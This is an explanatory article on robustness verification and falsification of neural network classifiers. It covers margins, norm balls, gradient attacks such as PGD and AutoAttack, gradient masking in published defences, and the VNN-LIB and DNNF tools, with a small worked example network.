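# Formal falsification and robustness verification of neural network classifiers

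## The question asked of a classifier and its possible answers

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its answer can change when the input changes slightly, even imperceptibly. Robustness verification is the attempt to prove that no small change to a given input alters the answer, and falsification is the search for one that does. Both start from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the network must do.

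*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an article from the AI company DeepMind, shows a picture of a three-toed sloth that a network classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, the network classified the picture as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Such an input is an adversarial example. Verification researchers usually call it a counterexample because it disproves a claim about the network.

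### Scores, layers and ReLU

A classifier computes one number for each class, the score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A network for handwritten digits therefore has ten outputs. Between the input and the scores lie layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the computation of layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i · z_(i−1) + b_i)

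where z_(i−1) is the list of values from the layer before, W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a list of constants and σ is a simple function, which usually acts on each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron. Training sets the weights and constants. Verification starts afterwards and treats them as fixed numbers.

In most networks discussed here, σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. It is linear on each side of zero, so as long as no neuron's input changes sign, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and its smallest value over a box is easy to find. A neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the set of inputs under study. Unstable neurons make the problem difficult because k of them allow up to 2^k combinations of signs.

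### Norm balls and the MNIST digits

A claim about small changes to an input needs a measure of their size. The norm ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, and under the ℓ2 norm, it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If one coordinate rises by 0.3, another falls by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5. For inputs with two coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. Liu and colleagues list ℓ∞ among the common choices because it leads to linear constraints, which keep each coordinate within its own interval.

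Much of the research uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The rules of the *mnist challenge*, a public call for attacks on a trained MNIST network, set ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each pixel may change by up to 0.3, independently of the others, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. A black pixel can become as light as 0.3, and a middle grey of 0.5 can become anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Another common setting is ε = 0.1.

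A radius means little unless the norm is stated. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by the full ℓ∞ radius ε produces an ℓ2 distance of 28ε, which is 2.8 at ε = 0.1 and 8.4 at ε = 0.3. There is also a limit to the ℓ∞ radius at which an MNIST classifier can be robust. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every MNIST image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so it cannot be robust at 0.5 on images of two different digits.

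### The margin and a running example

The margin m(x) at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The answer is correct while the margin is positive. A classifier is robust at an input, for a given norm and radius, if

the minimum of m(x) over the norm ball > 0.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) and *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) both state the condition in this form. A tie, where the margin is exactly zero, counts as a failure. With ten classes, the correct class must score higher than all nine rivals. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes adding a linear layer that subtracts each rival's score from the correct class's score. The task is then to prove that every difference stays positive.

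The following network, the running example, is small enough to work through by hand.

- The inputs are x1 and x2.
- The hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).
- Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores h1 + h2.
- The margin of class A is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

The starting input is (0, 0), where both neurons equal 0, the margin is 2.5 and the answer is A. At (2, 0), both neurons equal 2, the margin is −1.5 and the answer changes to B. The question is whether the answer remains A throughout the ℓ∞ ball around (0, 0), for radius 1 and for radius 1.5. The ball of radius 1 is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1.

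Both neurons have an input of exactly 0 at the starting point, so both are unstable at any positive radius. Troxell and colleagues build one family of test cases for verifiers in the same way, with a constant score for the correct class and a sum of ReLUs for each rival class. They establish the true answers by a separate mathematical argument, but the cases can still be hard for verifiers because so many neurons have inputs close to zero.

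### Proved, violated and unknown

A robustness question has three possible verdicts. "Proved" means that no counterexample exists in the ball. "Violated" means that a tool has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. "Unknown" means that the tool stopped without an answer, because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. Competition files use "unsat" for proved and "sat" for violated, because the condition the solver tries to satisfy is that an input lies in the ball and the network misclassifies it.

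An attack is an algorithm that searches for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A falsification engine, or falsifier, takes a network and a formal specification and searches for an input that violates the specification, which may concern something other than robustness. A verifier tries to prove that no counterexample exists.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in "proved" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "unknown" would be sound. Kohli and colleagues describe a DeepMind method as sound but incomplete, because its computed bound may be too loose to prove a property that is true. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, and *Cascading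 Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) states that the computation required by complete methods grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

Some authors use the verdicts less strictly. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete solver may return "violated" only because its approximation is too loose. Maleki and colleagues likewise write that a loose verifier can identify robust inputs as non-robust. Such results come without a counterexample, so the accurate verdict is "unknown".

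### Two bounds on one minimum

Search gives an upper bound on m*, the smallest margin in the ball, and proof gives a lower bound, as Zhang (2021) presents them in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. No input in the ball has a margin below m*, so the margin at any input in the ball that an attack tries is an upper bound on m*. If that margin is zero or negative, the verdict is "violated".

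A verifier computes a lower bound on m*. It replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler set or formula that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly others. The extra values can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the smallest margin in the relaxation is at most m*. If that margin is positive, the verdict is "proved".

The running example shows both bounds at a radius of 0.5, which is smaller than either radius in the question. At the input (0.5, 0), both neurons equal 0.5 and the margin is 1.5, so m* is at most 1.5. Throughout this square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 1, so each neuron is at most 1 and the margin is at least 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The true minimum therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and because it is positive, the classifier is robust at radius 0.5.

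The lower bound is loose because the neuron h1 reaches 1 only at (0.5, 0.5) and h2 only at (0.5, −0.5), so no input brings both to 1. This does not affect the verdict here, but in other cases the looseness leaves the lower bound below zero while every margin the attack has found is positive, and the verdict is "unknown".

Bound propagation does this calculation systematically, computing limits on every neuron, layer by layer, over the whole ball. When the limits are too loose, branch and bound can help by splitting the question into cases, for instance one where a certain neuron is on and one where it is off. It bounds each case until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample.

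The critical ε of an input is the radius at which counterexamples first appear. A counterexample found by search gives an upper bound on it, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. In the running example, the proof at radius 0.5 and the wrong answer at (2, 0) place the critical ε between 0.5 and 2.

### From one input to a test set

Researchers usually report results for many inputs at once, with three figures.

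- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds a counterexample within the radius.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break.
- Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

Suppose a network classifies 98 of 100 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 49 of those 98. The attack success rate is 50% and the measured robust accuracy is 49%. This measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a better verifier might prove more images robust.

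The gap between the upper and lower bounds can be wide. Maleki and colleagues give an MNIST example in which the upper bound was 48%. A lightweight verifier certified 14% of the images, and a tighter one that needs more computation certified only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish. Running the lightweight verifier first and the tighter one on the remaining images certified 36%. The true figure therefore lay between 36% and 48%, with 12% of the images undecided. The rise from 14% to 36% came entirely from the verifiers, since the network was the same in every run.

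The figures also depend on how the network was trained. An undefended network is trained only for ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training uses inputs found by an attack, and certified training uses bounds like those a verifier computes. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported an early result of certified training, an MNIST classifier with a provable error below 5.8% against any ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.1, or a certified accuracy above 94.2%.

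### Origins

Formal verification of neural networks predates the discovery of adversarial examples. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the origin along that coordinate, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted a guarantee that the network's predictions would too. Their tool enclosed the network's smooth activation function in a staircase of boxes and passed the result to a solver. If the solver found a violation that did not occur in the real network, the tool made the boxes smaller and tried again.

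They obtained a guarantee of 0.575 metres, and at 0.55 metres the tool found a real violation. Even at this size, greater precision took much longer. One check took the solver 0.13 seconds with coarse boxes, about 30 seconds with boxes ten times finer and about 27 hours with boxes a hundred times finer.

This was a guarantee about the range of one numerical output. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, said it was unclear what safety would mean for a classifier. It suggested a possible answer in the "local safety" of a follow-up paper, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012). Local safety means that inputs close to a training example should produce outputs close to that example's output. The norm-ball question applies a similar condition to a classifier, except that the class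 must stay the same, rather than the output staying close.

Interest in that question grew out of work on image recognition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples empirically, in 2013. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label and found that imperceptible changes were enough. Defences and faster attacks followed.

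It was difficult to measure how well the defences worked. Researchers would train a network on the output of an attack, run the same attack again and report that it succeeded less often. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, showed how this can mislead. They retrained an MNIST network on counterexamples from one algorithm. The network then looked more robust when measured with that algorithm, but a more accurate algorithm showed no improvement.

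They proposed the distance to the nearest counterexample, the critical ε, as a measure independent of any particular attack. They used it to calculate how often the distance falls below a threshold and the average distance when it does. Their threshold was 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their estimate of the distance still relied on a search, which covered only the region around each input where the network is linear and could miss a closer counterexample outside it.

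Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a blog post of 2017, drew the general conclusion. Testing can establish that at least n inputs cause failures, whereas a security guarantee requires that at most n do. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." (Their post also credits Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 system with proving that a network's class stays constant over a neighbourhood, which goes beyond what that system did.)

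The two authors also described the limits of verification. The norm ball is a convenient shape, and researchers keep it small so that people will agree that everything inside belongs to one class. The full region of inputs that should get the same label is presumably larger and less regular. A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of an input that someone chose to check, and nobody can list all future inputs. Even a network with a proof for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would have none for the next digit somebody writes, unless that digit fell inside one of the 10,000 balls.

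## Searching for a misclassified input with gradients

An attacker tries to lower the margin to zero. With 784 pixels to change, random trials rarely succeed, so most attacks use the gradient, the list of rates at which a function changes as each input coordinate changes. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute them with respect to the pixels, and this takes about as much computation as running the network once more. Anyone who has the weights can therefore calculate how to change every pixel at once. Researchers call this the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

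The attack needs a loss L, a function that should rise as the network comes closer to a wrong answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise during training. It converts the scores s_i into probabilities and takes the logarithm of the correct class's probability:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j), L = −log p_y

where y is the correct class. A simpler choice is the negative of the margin, L = −m.

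### The fast gradient sign method

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It takes a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at x. Each pixel rises by ε if its entry in the gradient is positive and falls by ε if the entry is negative. If the loss were linear over the ℓ∞ ball, no other input in the ball would have a higher loss. Many weak effects add up: if every one of 784 pixels has a slope of only 0.01 in one direction or the other, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.784.

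Networks are not linear over the whole ball, so the best direction at x may be a poor one farther from x. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) that the method's designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest possible change.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a version that, for the ℓ∞ norm, repeats

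x_(k+1) = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)))

where α is the step size. The attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. For images, the attack also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
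4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, then restart from another random point if no counterexample has turned up.

For the ℓ2 norm, the step is the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

PGD's extra steps matter most at medium radii. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran FGSM and PGD on a small undefended MNIST network. At ε = 0.15, the network still classified 60.20% of the test images correctly under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD.

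### PGD on the running example

In the running example, m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Take L = −m and start PGD at (0.1, 0). Both neurons are on, so m = 2.5 − 2·x1 nearby, and the gradient of m is (−2, 0). The search moves right. With a step size of 0.5 and ε = 1.5, it visits these points:

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0.1, 0) | 2.3 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 1.3 |
| 2 | (1.1, 0) | 0.3 |
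| 3 | (1.5, 0), clipped from 1.6 | −0.5 |

The last point is a counterexample, so the verdict at radius 1.5 is "violated". At ε = 1, the search stops at (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. The gradient still points to the right, but the projection returns every further step to the same point. The attack finds no counterexample, so on its own it leaves the verdict at "unknown".

In general the search reaches (ε, 0), where m = 2.5 − 2ε. This falls to zero at ε = 1.25, which lowers the upper bound on the critical ε from 2 to 1.25.

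A search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both neurons have an input of −0.5 and are off, so the margin is 2.5 at every nearby point and the gradient is zero. The same happens everywhere in the left quarter of the square, between its two diagonals. Starts in the other three quarters all lead to a margin of 2.5 − 2ε. A random start therefore stalls with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all stall with probability 1/1024. The computed gradient is also zero at (0, 0), the input under test, because common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, so FGSM from there would return the original input.

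### Carlini and Wagner's loss and the smallest change

PGD fixes the radius and looks for the worst input inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. They minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size (squared, in their ℓ2 attack), and f is a loss that falls to zero or below exactly when the network answers t. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

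Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random instances. The best was the margin loss

f = max(max_(i≠t) s_i − s_t, 0)

which is the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, cut off at zero. On MNIST, with a randomly chosen target, it found counterexamples at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. The same gap computed from probabilities instead of scores succeeded in only 44% of cases. When the aim is any wrong class rather than one target, the corresponding loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, or −m.

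If c is too small, the search stays near the original input and never finds a misclassified one. If c is too large, the first steps move toward the wrong class regardless of distance. The attack therefore uses 20 rounds of binary search to search for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

The running example shows why there is such a value. Along the x1 axis to the right of (0, 0), the attack minimises δ² + c · max(2.5 − 2δ, 0). For c below 1.25, the minimum lies at δ = c, where the margin is still positive. For c of 1.25 or more, it lies at δ = 1.25, on the boundary between the classes.

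Carlini and Wagner make the search more reliable in two more ways. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. They also restart the search from random points that are no further from the original input than the closest counterexample found so far.

They tested the new attacks against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

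### When only the label is visible

A decision-based attack uses only the class the network predicts, not its weights or scores. It starts from a misclassified input, which may be far from the original, and moves towards the original while keeping the input misclassified. In the running example, the network classifies the original input (0, 0) as A and the starting input (2, 0) as B. It classifies (1, 0) as A and (1.5, 0) as B, so the boundary lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval converges to (1.25, 0).

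When the input has many dimensions, the attack must also find the direction in which the boundary is closest. The Boundary Attack tries small random moves and keeps those that come closer to the original without restoring the correct label. HopSkipJump estimates the direction from the labels of random inputs near the boundary. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes RayS as a discrete search that estimates no gradient. These attacks need many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues write that they can match gradient-based attacks if they run until they converge.

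A transfer attack uses no feedback from the target. It builds a counterexample on a substitute network, and the target may also misclassify it. This is a weak test of a defence. Djilani and colleagues found that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained network from 2020.

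### How a search fails on a network that is not robust

The simplest reason a gradient search misses a misclassified input is that it takes too few steps. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the allowed interval for a mid-grey pixel is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. Accuracy still fell to 0.41% because their network was so fragile. On a more robust network, the same settings could overstate its robustness.

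The loss can also be higher for a correctly classified input than for a misclassified one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give two altered versions of an image whose correct class is 4. In the first, class 4 has a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up has 20.24%. In the second, class 4 has 34.74% and class 6 has 57.45%. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher for the first version (1.196 against 1.057), although only the second is a counterexample. In their tests on adversarially trained networks, for between 1.5% and 3% of images, PGD ended on a high-loss input that was still correctly classified, while another attack found a counterexample.

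A more serious problem is gradient masking, where the gradients are zero, random or misleading although counterexamples lie nearby. Multiplying every score by 100 is enough to cause it, even though this changes none of the network's answers. In the running example, the margin at (0.1, 0) rises from 2.3 to 230. The probability of class B becomes e^(−230), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero. The gradient of the margin is (−200, 0), which still gives the correct search direction.

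Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found vanishing gradients in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and a gradient attack on the cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients. The full set of attacks in the study reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

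### Defences that misled the search

Several defences in the late 2010s owed their good results to masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on masking that results from the defence's design, which they called obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three kinds and built an attack for each.

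- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence rounds its input. The attack runs the defence as usual but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If the layer merely cleans up the image, the approximation can be a layer that changes nothing.
- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
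- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the input through a long chain of computations. The attack searches over a different variable, chosen so that it can bypass the chain.

The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Both defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. Their accuracies were 47% at a radius of 0.031 and 15% at 0.015.

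Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the radius falls short of 100% success;
- random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not raise the success rate.

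The signs are useful because each contradicts something that is always, or almost always, true when the search works well. For example, an attack with no limit on the radius should succeed, since it could replace the image with one from another class.

Designers of defences responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are written for one particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues then studied the papers and code for thirteen defences from leading conferences. With existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. The original evaluations had used attacks that were too complicated, poorly aimed or copied from work on another defence.

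One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values are largest, so the scores jump and the gradient is informative only very close to the input. Its designers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations and took 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defence had destroyed the robustness that the training supplied.

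Another of the thirteen defenses adds noise to each input and rejects the input if the scores shift too much. Its designers claimed that it detects 71.4% of counterexamples. Such a detector tends to flag inputs from standard attacks because these attacks push the network to extreme confidence or stop right at the class boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an input whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The classifier mislabeled every input they produced this way, and the detector caught none of them. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

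### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a fixed test that every new defence should at least pass. PGD requires the user to choose the step size, number of steps, loss and number of restarts, and a poor choice makes a network look robust. Their test, AutoAttack, fixes all of these in advance and runs four different attacks.

| Part | What it does | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic steps, on cross-entropy | 100 steps |
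| APGD-T | the same search, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB-T | looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square | random search that reads scores and uses no gradient | 5,000 queries |

APGD begins with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, starting after step 22 of a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best input so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the ball before refining the most promising input.

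APGD-T uses a targeted form of the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand rescaling. The basic version is

DLR = −(s_y − max_(i≠y) s_i) / (s_(1) − s_(3))

where s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged. (The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the running example.) The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Averaged over 43 defended networks, the best PGD setting left 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy, APGD left 54.00%, and APGD with DLR left 48.53%.

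An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Each attack does much worse than the best of the four on at least one network. In its worst case, APGD-CE left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB-T and under 12 for APGD-T.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the other network, whose designers had used PGD with 180 restarts, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than published. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. On all nine MNIST networks in the study, at ε = 0.3, Square was the strongest single attack or tied for strongest, although it uses no gradients. This is the second warning sign listed above,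 and it suggests that gradients on these networks are somewhat misleading even where most of the robustness is real.

### Standard evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test in 2026, mostly through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's current standard tool, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 robust models on the leaderboard, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. PGD alone still overestimates a network's robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 4/255. One classifier scored 48.4% against 100-step PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack, and the gap for several others was two to three points.

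Researchers often shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and it reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Checks for masking have also become routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) confirms that Square is weaker than the gradient attacks on its network, as it should be if the gradients are useful. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates these checks and detected masking in 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

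Newer attacks improve on AutoAttack mainly in speed. SDM, an attack by Liu, Hu and colleagues, first lowers the probability of the correct class, then concentrates the remaining probability on a single wrong class. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, its success rate averaged 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's success rate by an average of 0.41 points. On one large ImageNet network, using a single graphics processor, AutoAttack caused errors on 70.52% of images in 112 hours, and SDM caused errors on 70.31% in about three hours.

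When there are many classes, AutoAttack can miss misclassified inputs because its targeted parts try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, instead rank the wrong classes by dividing each one's score gap to the predicted class by the rate at which the gap can close, which is the size of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class that is far behind but catches up quickly can be the better target. In one of their examples, the successful target ranked 52nd by score. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their method, MALT, broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some more, using 1,900 passes through the network per image instead of 9,727. On MNIST, AutoAttack's nine targets already include every wrong digit, so better targeting can save time but cannot add new targets.

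*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests 29 of the most robust models on RobustBench and reports that the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability (p_max − p_y) beats other losses in a single attack. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar loss unreliable on undefended networks. The results probably differ because an undefended network gives probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly change near the original image, whereas adversarially trained networks are usually less confident.

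These gains are small because the networks already have usable gradients. A new defence that masks gradients may still need an attack designed for it. RobustBench can include the result, since its leaderboard lists the best known accuracy of each defence beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

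## Falsification engines for general specifications

The attacks described so far search a norm ball for an input that changes the label. Many requirements have a different form. DroNet, for example, is a network that steers a small drone by predicting a steering angle and a probability of collision from each camera image. Its designers might require the angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever that probability is at most 0.1. This requirement covers every possible image and involves no correct class, so an attack such as PGD has no label to change.

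A falsification engine handles requirements like this one. It reads the network from one file and the specification from another. Anyone can check the input it returns by running the network on it and testing each condition.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Most tools read the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores the layers and their weights. They read the specification in VNN-LIB, a small language derived from the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. This is the file for the running example at radius 1.5:

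```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.5))
(assert (<= X_0 1.5))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.5))
(assert (<= X_1 1.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs x1 and x2, Y_0 is the score of class A, and Y_1 is the score of class B. The first four assertions define the square, and the last requires B to score at least as high as A. The input (1.5, 0) and its scores, 2.5 for A and 3 for B, satisfy all five assertions, so the correct answer is "sat". Replacing 1.5 with 1 throughout encodes the same question for the smaller radius.

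With ten classes, the last assertion lists nine alternatives, one for each wrong class. An MNIST query also needs 794 declarations and 1,568 limits on pixels. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain that a robustness condition written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They also list more serious faults in the first version of the language. A file can refer to only one network, so users cannot specify that two networks agree. Users must negate their requirement by hand, which can introduce mistakes. The language has no formal definition, and ONNX has a similar weakness, since its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one vague sentence.

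VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes several of these faults. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it has a formal grammar and strict types, and it allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one specification. It also comes with parsers, whereas under version 1.0 each team had written its own and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The transition is not complete, as some tools in the 2026 competition fell back to the 1.0 files when they did not recognize a construct.

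### DNNF: rewriting a specification as a robustness question

*Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents DNNF, a tool that rewrites a requirement so that existing attacks can work on it. This avoids the need for a new search method for each kind of requirement.

1. It negates the property. For DroNet, it now needs an image with a collision probability of at most 0.1 and an angle below −5 or above 5 degrees.
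2. It splits the negated property into cases at each "or". DroNet has two cases, one for each direction, and an image that satisfies either is a counterexample.
3. It writes each case as a list of linear inequalities in which a weighted sum of inputs and outputs is at most some constant. For a strict inequality, it lowers the constant to the next number that the computer can represent.
4. It adds a layer in front of the network that stretches the range from 0 to 1 into the permitted range of each input.
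5. It adds two layers behind the network. The first has one ReLU neuron per inequality, which is zero if the inequality holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails. The second has two outputs, the sum of those neurons and a constant zero.
6. It runs ordinary attacks on the extended network, which is now a classifier with two classes. A counterexample is any input where the sum does not exceed zero.

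In the DroNet case where one condition is an angle of −5 or less, an image might give a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of −2. The two added neurons would then equal 0.2 and 3, which sum to 3.2. An attack that lowers this sum to zero has found an image that meets both conditions.

In the running example at radius 1.5, the front layer maps each coordinate z to 3z − 1.5. The only inequality is m ≤ 0, where the margin m is the score of A minus the score of B, so the single added neuron computes ReLU(m). At z = (1, 0.5), which corresponds to the input (1.5, 0), the margin is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero.

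Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the rewritten properties do, so a verifier can use the rewritten properties too. The method also covers several networks at once, because DNNF can join them into one large network. Of 17 sets of test problems from earlier work, the method could express 16 in full. The exception was a cruise-control requirement about behaviour over time. DNNF fully supported 13, because it accepts only box-shaped input regions.

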